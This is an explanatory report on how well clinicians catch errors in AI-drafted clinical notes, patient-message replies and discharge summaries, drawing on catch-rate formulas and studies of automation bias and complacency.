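# How training, interface design and workflow affect whether clinicians catch errors in AI-generated text

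## AI-drafted clinical text and the clinician who signs it

Clinicians write notes after visits, replies to patients' messages, and summaries when patients leave hospital. In the last few years, hospitals and clinics have begun to draft these documents with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and produce new text in response to instructions. A clinician reviews and edits the AI draft, then signs or sends it. Drafts contain mistakes, and health systems rely on that clinician to catch them. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes this as a change in the clinician's job from decision-maker to reviewer of AI output, with the clinician as the "final filter".

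How hard the filtering is depends partly on the kind of text, and on what the clinician has to check it against.

### Four kinds of draft

The most common kind of AI-drafted clinical text is the visit note from an ambient scribe, software that drafts clinical notes from consultations. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* describes the roll-out at Cleveland Clinic, a large US hospital group. With consent, the software records the conversation. An LLM turns the recording into a formatted note, which appears in the patient's electronic record for the clinician to review, edit and sign.

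Besides the recording, ambient scribing products may use context that the user adds and information from the health record, according to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. The guidance also lists many outputs, including transcripts, summaries, referral letters, letters to patients, clinical codes and suggested tasks, so one misheard word can end up in several places. Products differ in what they show the clinician next to the note, and NHS England suggests that buyers ask whether users can open and correct the transcript. Clinicians who can't open it can check the note only against their memory of the visit.

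In a patient portal, the website or app through which patients write to their care team, the AI instead drafts a reply to one written message. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study at a Dutch academic hospital from March to June 2024, describes how this worked inside Epic, the record software with the largest share of the US hospital market. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted incoming messages into four categories (general, results, medications, paperwork), each with its own instructions. GPT-4 then received the instructions for that category, the patient's message and selected items from the chart, such as age, allergies, medication list and future appointments. Both models are now old, but the design still matters because information elsewhere in the chart could not inform the reply.

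Clinicians find AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in their inbox and can edit or ignore them. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, found 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. In the live pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts and nearly always edited the ones they used before sending them. The reply goes directly to the patient, who may act on it the same day.

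A discharge summary draws on the record of a whole hospital stay. Its narrative part, called the hospital course, covers what happened between admission and discharge. According to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, the material is mostly free text and is spread across admission notes, ward round entries, operation notes, and laboratory and imaging results. One clinician often has to compile the summary even though a whole team gave the care, and perhaps no one on that team knows everything that happened.

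*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* tested a tool on mixed Korean and English records. For patients without a specialist consultation, the tool drafted notes from only the initial emergency record and the prescription list. Fixed rules then simplified the drug terms and added standard advice for the patient, so the physician reviewed a mixture of generated and prewritten text. Whoever looks after the patient next works from the signed discharge summary. Late or inadequate summaries raise the risk of medication errors and preventable readmissions, according to *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*.

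Written diagnostic suggestions differ from other AI-drafted clinical text because nobody signs them. A clinician describes a case or asks a question, and the model returns prose about possible diagnoses, tests or treatments. With a stand-alone tool, the model receives what the clinician chose to type. The answer reaches the patient through what the clinician does next, such as placing an order, writing a prescription or adding a line to the note, so catching an error means not acting on it. The record may show the decision without the text that prompted it.

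### What the signature does

In the United States, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal insurance programme for older people, makes payment depend on signatures. Its fact sheet *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024) defines a handwritten signature as a mark "signifying knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". When a scribe has written the entry, the clinician's signature authenticates both the document and the care it describes. CMS revised the fact sheet in July 2025. LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* reports that it now explicitly requires clinicians to sign records that AI or dictation software has transcribed.

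NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes users responsible and accountable for the accuracy of what goes into the record. They must check every note soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and correct any inaccuracies before filing the note. NHS England published this guidance in spring 2026, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026).

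Once a clinician there has signed the summary as accurate, the organisation may delete the recording and the transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. The signed note is then the only written account of the conversation.

In *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems*, Elsayed (2026) points out that clinicians are legally responsible for a note's accuracy, while vendors control the system's design, updates and data handling.

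### How widely clinicians use these tools

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a national survey that ran from April to October 2025. After weighting to represent the country, 77% of the 2,203 hospitals used generative AI, up from 32% in the survey a year earlier.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, found that 81% of physicians use AI. That figure includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offers. The other 72% named at least one way they use AI.

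| Use | US hospitals, 2025 (Richwine and colleagues) | US physicians, 2024 (American Medical Association) | US physicians, early 2026 (American Medical Association) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | 73% (ambient documentation) | 21% | 28% (visit notes, charts or billing codes) |
| Portal messages | 42% | 9% | 19% (draft replies) |
| Discharge documents | 34% (discharge summaries) | 20% | 30% (discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes) |
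| Diagnosis | 54% (clinical decision support) | 12% | 17% (assistive diagnosis) |

A hospital counts as a user if anyone there uses the tool, while a physician counts only if the tool is part of their own practice, which probably explains much of the gap between 73% and 28% in the hospital and physician columns. The categories also don't match exactly. The hospital figure for decision support, for example, includes older predictive software that doesn't write prose.

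British figures are less settled. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 1,003 general practitioners (GPs) in August 2025 and found that 14% used an ambient scribe and another 39% intended to start soon. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 598 GPs and found that 40% used one and another 23% had used one in the past. Some of the difference may be real growth. But both surveys were online, and GPs interested in AI scribes may have been more likely to respond, so neither figure is a reliable national estimate.

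The best evidence on written clinical answers is usage data from one product, OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinicians' questions. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital studied how clinicians use it. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of queries, and clinicians often asked about treatment outside their own specialty.

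### How a draft can be wrong

Take an invented consultation. A man of 70 sees his doctor about chest pain, and his daughter comes along. The draft note could go wrong in four ways:

- An omission is a clinically relevant fact that the draft leaves out. The man mentions that he stopped his blood thinner last week, and the note has nothing about it.
- An unsupported statement is something the draft asserts without basis in the conversation or record (many studies call this a hallucination or confabulation). The note has "lungs clear", but the doctor never listened to his chest.
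- A wrong detail is a real fact with an error in it. He takes 25 mg of a heart drug and the note has 50 mg.
- A wrong attribution assigns a fact to the wrong person. The daughter talks about her own asthma, and it turns up in her father's history.

Types of error overlap in practice. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, warn that a model could turn a tentative discussion into a definite action. If the doctor wondered aloud about a scan and the note reads "scan to be arranged", one researcher might classify this as a wrong detail and another as an unsupported statement. Studies' error counts depend partly on such choices.

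Clinicians also copy passages from old notes into new ones, and Elsayed describes how this can spread a documentation error into later visits, billing and legal records. Poor records matter even without AI. The Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, cites an analysis of more than 65,000 closed malpractice cases, 20% of which involved a documentation failure. Half of the cases with a documentation failure ended in severe injury or death, compared with 41% of the rest. Malpractice claims are a highly selected group, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often a bad note harms someone, and the failures included findings that nobody wrote down.

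Omissions are the hardest of the four types to see, because nothing on the page prompts the doctor to check. A doctor who reads "Lungs clear" can ask whether it is true, and may notice that it conflicts with what they remember doing. To catch the missing blood thinner, the doctor has to remember unaided that it was mentioned, or compare the note with the transcript.

Checking for omissions also takes more work than checking for false statements. The reviewer checks for false statements by going through the short draft line by line, but checking for omissions means going through the source, which could be a twenty-minute conversation or a three-week hospital stay. Every summary leaves things out on purpose, so the reviewer must also judge whether a missing fact matters, and careful clinicians can disagree about that.

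Preston and colleagues similarly distinguish conspicuous hallucinations, which may be easy to spot, from omissions and shifts in meaning, which can leave a note that looks plausible and professionally written. They add that the scribe produces its summary after the conversation, so the clinician has to review it from memory, sometimes at the end of a day with several similar consultations. Their article is a viewpoint rather than an experiment, but the difference in how easy these errors are to spot follows from the task itself.

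### The sign-off argument

Everyone involved accepts that AI drafts contain errors, but the usual argument for using them is that a clinician checks each one first. NHS England lists user review and approval among the controls an organisation should have in place, and the Betsy Lehman Center says clinicians must check AI-generated text for errors. According to Preston and colleagues, the underlying assumption is that any risk left after drafting can be controlled because clinicians remain responsible for reviewing and correcting the output.

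Spelled out, the argument needs five premises.

1. The clinician reads the draft before signing or sending it.
2. The clinician has the information needed to recognise an error, whether from memory, the transcript, the record or medical knowledge.
3. The clinician notices the error.
4. The clinician corrects it before the text goes into the record or to the patient.
5. Errors that slip through become visible to whoever monitors the system, so that somebody can fix the tool or the way people review its output.

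Reading a draft, knowing the correct facts, noticing an error and correcting it are separate steps. A doctor can read every word and still not know that a colleague changed the dose on another ward. A doctor who knows the right dose can still miss a wrong one in the draft, for instance through automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output despite contrary evidence that the person has or could easily get. A doctor may also notice a small error and leave it because the next patient is waiting.

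The fifth premise, which concerns the organisation more than the individual, is that a missed error leaves some trace that an auditor can find or a colleague can report. NHS England assumes this when it tells adopters to audit clinical documentation, review incident reports and collect their own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

The argument fails if any one of its premises fails. This is easy to see with the first four, since an error stays in the text whichever step breaks down. Small losses also add up. If each of the four steps worked for nine in ten of the errors that reached it, the catch rate, meaning the share of the draft's errors that the reviewer notices and corrects, would be about 66% (0.9⁴). About a third of the errors would remain in the signed text.

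Failure of the fifth premise causes harm more slowly. The organisation cannot tell whether the clinician is catching most errors or very few. Few reported errors could mean that the drafts are good and the review careful, or that nobody is finding the mistakes. The organisation can't tell from the signature either, because it looks the same whether the clinician checked every line or none.

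## Errors produced, errors caught and errors that remain

To judge how well clinicians check AI drafts, an organisation needs to know how many errors the drafts contained before anyone looked at them. This is the produced error rate, p, the average number of errors per draft before review. If c is the catch rate, the remaining error rate, in the text that the clinician signs or sends, follows from the two:

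remaining rate = p × (1 − c)

If drafts average 0.5 errors and clinicians catch 60% of them, signed documents average 0.2 errors. A better model reduces the number of errors in drafts, and better review increases the share that clinicians catch, so a hospital can reach the same remaining error rate with either one.

Researchers also report the share of drafts with at least one error, which is a different number from p. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial ambient scribes. Medical residents read scripts of 11 real outpatient visits aloud, with a researcher playing the patient, and then checked the 44 draft notes. They found 127 errors, or 2.9 per draft, which is p in the formula. The errors were all in 31 of the notes, so 70% of drafts had at least one. The paper appeared in January 2025, so neither figure describes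 today's scribes. The true p may also have been higher, since the residents could count only the errors they noticed.

### All three rates on the same notes

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) measured how many errors speech recognition, an older technology, produced in clinical notes, how many were caught and how many remained. The study followed 217 notes that physicians dictated in 2016 at two US healthcare organisations. Speech recognition software transcribed each dictation, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcript of every recording, replaying the audio at different speeds, and compared all three versions of the note with it. Two physicians then judged which errors were clinically significant, meaning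 that they could plausibly change how someone interprets the note.

| Version of the note | Clinically significant errors in 217 notes | Errors per note | Share removed at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software draft | 468 | 2.2 | – |
| After the transcriptionist | 41 | 0.19 | 91% |
| After the physician signed | 21 | 0.10 | 49% |

The physicians' own catch rate was therefore about 49% of the errors that the transcriptionists had left. This is a net figure, because a physician can also add errors while editing. When trivial errors are included, the physicians reduced the total by only 29%, from 461 to 328. They seem to have fixed important mistakes more often than unimportant ones, so a catch rate means little unless the reader knows which errors it covers.

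One of the errors that remained was in an instruction for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. The physician had dictated a dose every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", which left a sentence that still read well, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put the phrase back.

The 468 errors came from speech recognition software in 2016, so they can't be used to estimate an LLM's error rate. The overall catch rate of about 96% doesn't apply to AI drafts either, because a transcriptionist caught most of the errors that were caught, and today's drafts usually go straight to the clinician. Many of the software's mistakes were also obvious nonsense, such as a patient "driving an Academy" instead of a Camry. The method of counting errors in the draft and in the signed version against the same recording can still be used for AI drafts, but the count depends on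 who does it. On a subset of notes, each of the two annotators missed about 22% of the errors that the other found.

### What the catch rate is made of

The first four premises of the sign-off argument are steps that an error has to pass through before it disappears from the text. Written as probabilities, they multiply to give the catch rate:

c = P(reads) × P(has the information | reads) × P(notices | reads and has the information) × P(corrects | notices)

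The vertical bar means "given that". Each conditional probability covers only the errors for which the previous step succeeded, so P(notices) excludes errors in passages the clinician skipped. The conditions matter because the steps tend to fail together. When busy, a clinician may skip more of the text and pay less attention to the rest, so multiplying separate averages for reading and noticing would give the wrong catch rate.

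Unless a hospital splits c into its steps, it could easily spend money improving the wrong one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that clinicians read 90% of the passages with errors, have the information to recognise half of the errors they read, notice 80% of those and correct 95% of what they notice. The catch rate is then 34%. Training that made them notice every recognisable error would raise it only to 43%. Giving them the missing information, perhaps by showing the transcript beside the note, would raise it to 68% if nothing else changed.

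The weak step also varies with the type of error. Catching omissions depends most on the clinician's memory of the visit, and omissions made up 88 of the 127 errors in the scribe test by Biro and colleagues. That memory fades with delay. Half of the dictated notes that Zhou and colleagues studied were signed more than 23 hours after coming back from the transcriptionist, so many physicians were probably checking them against a day-old memory.

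*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (October 2025) examined a tool for drafting emergency discharge notes at a Seoul hospital. The tool used a version of Meta's Llama3-8B that the researchers had trained further on medical text. An audit of 50 drafts found one unsupported statement, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who edited that draft (83%) removed the statement, and the least experienced one left it in. This catch rate is based on a single error.

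The audit also found six omissions. When the same physicians wrote these notes by hand, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes. The researchers take this as a sign that the missing facts weren't critical. It is also hard to give a catch rate for omissions when clinicians writing on their own so often leave out the same thing.

Replies to patients add a complication because clinicians can ignore a draft, in which case its errors are never sent. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists three live pilots in which clinicians used between 12% and 20% of GPT-4's drafts, although one later reached 36%. The drafts they choose are probably better than average. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automatic LLM-based checker counted 0.27 errors per draft among those that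 clinicians used, against a comparison rate of 0.69. The researchers had expected obvious flaws to put clinicians off, while subtler mistakes in clinical reasoning might go unnoticed.

A clinician who discards a draft because its tone is wrong may not have noticed its errors, even though the patient never sees them. For portal messages, it therefore makes sense to calculate p only over the drafts that clinicians use. Otherwise, discarded drafts make clinicians' checking look better than it is.

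### What a recorded error rate can hide

Most organisations can't observe p or c directly. They have the errors that clinicians caught and then took the trouble to report. If q is the share of caught errors that someone reports, then

recorded rate = p × c × q

Take three invented clinics where clinicians report everything they catch, so q is 1.

| Clinic | Produced (p) | Catch rate (c) | Caught and recorded, per draft | Remaining, per draft |
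|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Clinics A and B each record 60 errors per 1,000 drafts, but clinic A's signed documents contain 140 errors per 1,000 and clinic B's contain 40. Clinic C looks worse than clinic A because its clinicians check more carefully and record twice as many errors, but its patients are better off.

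Rearranging the two formulas shows how much the missing number matters:

remaining rate = recorded rate × (1 − c) / (c × q)

If clinicians reported every error they caught, a recorded rate of 0.06 errors per draft would mean that fewer than 0.01 errors per draft remained at a catch rate of 90%, and 0.54 at a catch rate of 10%. Incomplete reporting widens the range further. If clinicians reported only one in ten of the errors they caught, clinics A and B would each record a reassuringly low 6 errors per 1,000 drafts, while clinic A would still sign off 140 errors per 1,000 drafts.

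Surveys of users have the same problem. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of the 141 British GPs who used a scribe reported finding errors in 10–30% of their documentation. They could report only the errors they found, so the figure depends on how well they checked as well as how often the scribe made mistakes. Another 16% of users said they corrected 10% of their notes or fewer, which could mean that the scribe made few errors or that they didn't read the notes closely. Recorded error rates can also change over time with the same software if clinicians change how they check or report.

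Measuring c separately takes extra work. Researchers can count the errors in both the drafts and the signed documents, as Zhou and colleagues did, or give clinicians drafts containing errors that the researchers already know about.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty replies

Joshua Biro, Raj Ratwani and colleagues at MedStar Health, a hospital group in the Baltimore–Washington area, took the second approach for replies to patients. They published the results in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics each went through 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, edited the replies as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the 18 drafts contained seeded errors, meaning mistakes placed there on purpose so that the researchers would know whether a reviewer caught them. Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing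 of AI in Healthcare*, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describe them:

- a typing error in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that failed to convey how urgent a possible blood clot was
- a reply with general advice about stomach viruses, for a child with the signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment

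epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of 20 physicians failed to fix each of four errors in AI-drafted replies. Only five caught the error involving ketoacidosis. One physician fixed all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply.

If 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, 5 to 7 (25–35%) caught it. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts, so the catch rate, c, was about 0.33. Four of the 18 drafts were faulty. Counting one error in each, the rate of errors produced, p, was 0.22 per draft. The rate of errors remaining was about 0.15, meaning that roughly one in seven of the replies physicians sent still contained a seeded error.

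Between 35% and 45% of physicians sent the faulty drafts without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% of physicians must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. They may have softened the tone or added a line but left the dangerous part in place. Counting edited drafts as checked would therefore overestimate how many errors these physicians caught.

Lack of information probably explains only a few of the misses. The physicians could see the patient's message, and ordinary medical knowledge should have been enough to recognise a possible clot or ketoacidosis. The failures were more likely in reading the text, noticing the errors or correcting them, though the published figures don't separate these steps.

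In the survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians still agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. Only one of the 20 physicians had caught every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had sent a reply with an error in it. "Safe" may have been a reasonable verdict on the batch as a whole, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no seeded errors. But a hospital that surveyed its clinicians about safety would have learned almost nothing about how often they caught errors.

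### How far the one-third figure travels

With only 20 participants, the estimates are imprecise. If 5 of 20 physicians catch an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 11% to 47%. All 20 worked for one health system, and physicians elsewhere may have different training or more time for messages. The small number of errors is probably a bigger limitation than the small number of physicians. Four errors can't represent all the errors an LLM makes, and replacing one of them with a more obvious one would have raised the average detection rate.

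The simulated setting could have affected the result in either direction. The physicians may have been less careful than usual because no real child could be harmed, or more careful because they knew they were in a study. They were also asked to review and edit the drafts, whereas clinicians in the live pilots ignored most of the drafts they got.

The frequency of errors is another difference from ordinary work. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty, and people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that first examined this effect, cutting the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

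Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, showed something similar with experts at work. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal caseload of a hospital's breast screening service, at a rate that kept cancer at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, so those seven must have been visible.

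If text review works the same way, physicians in live practice would catch fewer than a third of serious errors. That estimate may not hold, because finding a spot on an image is a different task from judging a paragraph. The two mammogram readings also differed in setting, not just frequency, since one was real work and the other was an experiment. And the experiment in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

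The gap in error frequency may also be modest. In an oncology simulation that Hu and colleagues reviewed, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. A drop from 22% to 7% is much smaller than one from 50% to 1%. One-third is therefore best read as the catch rate measured for four particular errors under fairly favourable conditions, and the catch rate for rare, serious errors in practice is quite possibly lower.

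### Trusting too much and trusting too little

Sending a faulty draft is an example of over-reliance, which means accepting output that is wrong. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake of rejecting or ignoring output that is correct, for example by deleting an accurate sentence or rewriting a reply that was fine. Every statement in a draft is either correct or wrong, and the clinician either accepts it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

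| | Clinician accepts it | Clinician changes or rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The statement is wrong** | Over-reliance: the error remains | The error is caught |
| **The statement is correct** | Correct text is kept | Under-reliance: correct text is lost or redone |

The catch rate uses only the top row. Imagine drafts with 1,000 statements, 20 of them wrong. A clinician who distrusts the tool and rewrites everything removes all 20 errors, for a catch rate of 100%. A second clinician catches 14 of the 20, or 70%, and needlessly changes 10 of the 980 correct statements. The first clinician has the higher catch rate but has also discarded all 980 correct statements, and isn't distinguishing good text from bad, since they would have rewritten a draft with no errors too.

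Rejecting correct text takes time, which is usually what the tool was supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers conclude that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than they would have spent writing their own. Some of that editing is necessary because the drafts contain mistakes, but a clinician who also redoes the good drafts spends editing time on every reply.

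Editing can also make the document worse, because reviewers can introduce errors of their own, which p × (1 − c) leaves out. In the Seoul study, three emergency physicians rated notes on a five-point scale without knowing who or what had written them. The unedited AI drafts averaged 4.45 for correctness and 4.34 for completeness, compared with 4.20 and 4.03 for physicians' handwritten notes. On those ratings, a physician who rejected every draft and started again would have caught every error in the drafts but produced worse notes.

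The physician-edited notes fell in between, at 4.38 for correctness and 4.23 for completeness. They were also more concise than the raw drafts, so some of the cuts may have removed correct and useful details. This is weak evidence of under-reliance, because the differences between edited and unedited notes were small, the raters agreed poorly about correctness, and both differences were no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted only each rater's first look at a case.

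A reviewer can catch more errors just by becoming more suspicious, but this also leads to more false alarms. In the mammogram study, the radiologists missed fewer cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic, but they also raised false alarms on more of the healthy cases (27% against 20%, a difference that could be chance). *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce misses of rare targets. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms.

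If clinicians catch a higher share of errors after a change to training or software, they may have become better at telling correct statements from incorrect ones, or they may only be changing more of the text overall. Researchers who deliberately insert errors can distinguish the two by also counting how often reviewers change correct statements.

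## Automation bias, complacency and the pull of fluent text

The physicians in Biro and colleagues' portal-message simulation could probably have recognised most of the errors in the messages they sent. Researchers often attribute such misses to automation bias, a term that tends to cover several different failures, each of which a hospital would have to fix differently.

The earlier invented note says "lungs clear" after a visit in which the doctor never listened to the patient's chest. The doctor might read the line, vaguely remember skipping the examination, and decide that the software must have picked something up. This is automation bias, because the doctor defers to the machine despite having contrary evidence. Alternatively, the doctor might never properly read the line, because the last fifty notes were fine and a patient is waiting. This is automation complacency, which means checking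 a machine's output less than its reliability warrants.

It's also possible that the doctor reads the line with reasonable care but doesn't doubt it, because it sounds just like something a competent colleague would write. In that case it doesn't matter that a machine wrote the note, since the doctor would have accepted the same sentence from a junior doctor.

Reminding clinicians that AI makes mistakes might make them less deferential to it, but it won't help clinicians who aren't reading the text. Giving those clinicians more time might help. Clinicians who find the prose convincing need a separate source to check it against.

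### Separating deference from poor checking

Automation bias and complacency are ideas from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Aviation researchers were the first to describe automation bias, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning.

The standard account, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), reviews the experiments on complacency and automation bias. Complacency appeared when people were doing several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't eliminate it. Automation bias led to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. It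 also affected experts and beginners, and teams as well as individuals.

Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation bias and complacency, which researchers had usually treated as separate problems, overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. Someone may follow wrong advice because they barely looked at the evidence against it. In that case, deference and poor checking are hard to tell apart unless someone records what the person looked at.

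Complacency is also hard to establish because it depends on how much checking the tool needs. A doctor who skims notes from an AI scribe that almost never makes mistakes may be using their time sensibly. However, AHRQ warns that people monitor automated systems especially poorly when the systems are very reliable. A low catch rate doesn't prove complacency by itself, because a researcher also has to know how often the tool is wrong and how much harm a missed error could do.

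Researchers can separate automation bias from complacency by varying how the machine fails. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tested automation bias with incorrect advice and complacency with missing advice. They looked at the first failure after a run of correct performance, when people had most reason to trust the system. In an AI draft, an unsupported statement resembles incorrect advice and an omission resembles missing advice. The match is imperfect because a summary that omits something still reads like a complete account.

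For clinical text, an experimenter could also vary the label, the workload or the writing.

| Explanation | What to vary | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The label on an identical draft ("AI" or "colleague") | More errors get through under the AI label, even when clinicians have looked at the contrary evidence |
| Complacency | The tool's past reliability, or the clinician's other work | Clinicians open fewer sources, read for less time and miss more errors when the tool has been reliable or they are busy |
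| Fluent text | The polish of the writing, with the same error and label | More errors get through in the polished version, even when clinicians think a colleague wrote it |

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Wrong advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount under both labels, and physicians at every level of expertise often failed to dismiss it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a proposed diagnosis acts as an anchor, and that people then look for features that fit it.

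Physicians may still think better of advice from a machine. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, another labelling experiment, they rated advice more highly when told it came from AI than when told it came from a human radiologist. All the advice was correct, though, so the experiment couldn't test whether this higher opinion leads to more mistakes.

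On this evidence, at least some of what researchers call automation bias is a general tendency to go along with advice. If so, a banner that says "AI-generated" may not make clinicians check a draft much more carefully. Senior doctors would also have the same problem when they sign notes that juniors wrote, a practice much older than LLMs.

### Wrong suggestions in breast imaging

The best-known demonstration that wrong AI suggestions mislead doctors predates most clinical use of LLMs. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in May 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system.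 Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for about 80% of mammograms when the system's suggestion was right and about 20% of the 12 mammograms when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists dropped from 82% to 46%. The inexperienced group was also the most likely to follow the system when it overrated how suspicious a mammogram was.

These effects are large, but they don't show how often radiologists make such mistakes at work. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The effects also come from comparing radiologists' accuracy after correct suggestions with their accuracy after wrong ones. Correct suggestions may have raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have managed alone, so the gap may overstate the harm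 from wrong ones.

Fluent prose can't have misled the radiologists in this experiment, because the suggestions they saw were categories, not paragraphs. They also had the contrary evidence, the mammogram itself, in front of them. Being misled despite this evidence fits the definition of automation bias, but without a comparison group that received the same suggestions from a human, it could equally be the general advice-taking that Gaube and colleagues found.

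In a 2026 eye-tracking study that Sánchez summarises, ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time when they had the AI's prompts.

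That is a direct observation of weaker checking, and it matches the missing-advice test for complacency. But the readers' gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong. If they had relaxed because software was helping, their gaze would probably have changed on other examinations too. The prompts more likely steered their attention, which is close to what Parasuraman and Manzey proposed. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test set.

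A clinician who relies on memory to check a visit note for omissions has less to work with than these readers, who had the missed cancer on the screen.

### Residents and wrong risk estimates

In an October 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents in Turkey 15 written breast-imaging cases instead of images. ChatGPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, had generated the fictional cases, and two radiologists had checked and edited them. Each case came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" as a percentage and a short interpretation.

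Each case had two versions, one with an estimate that agreed with the radiologists' judgement and one with a deliberately wrong estimate. The wrong estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the right ones. Each resident saw only one version of each case and chose a BI-RADS category and the next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

The ten early-stage residents, in their first three years, chose the correct next step in 77% of cases when the estimate was right and 45% when it was wrong. For malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The ten advanced residents, who had all completed a breast-imaging rotation, were correct in 91% of cases when the estimate was right and 89% when it was wrong.

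| Readers | Outcome | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Correct category | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Correct category | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Correct category | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Early-stage residents (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | Correct next step | 77.3% | 45.3% |
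| Advanced residents (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | Correct next step | 90.7% | 89.3% |

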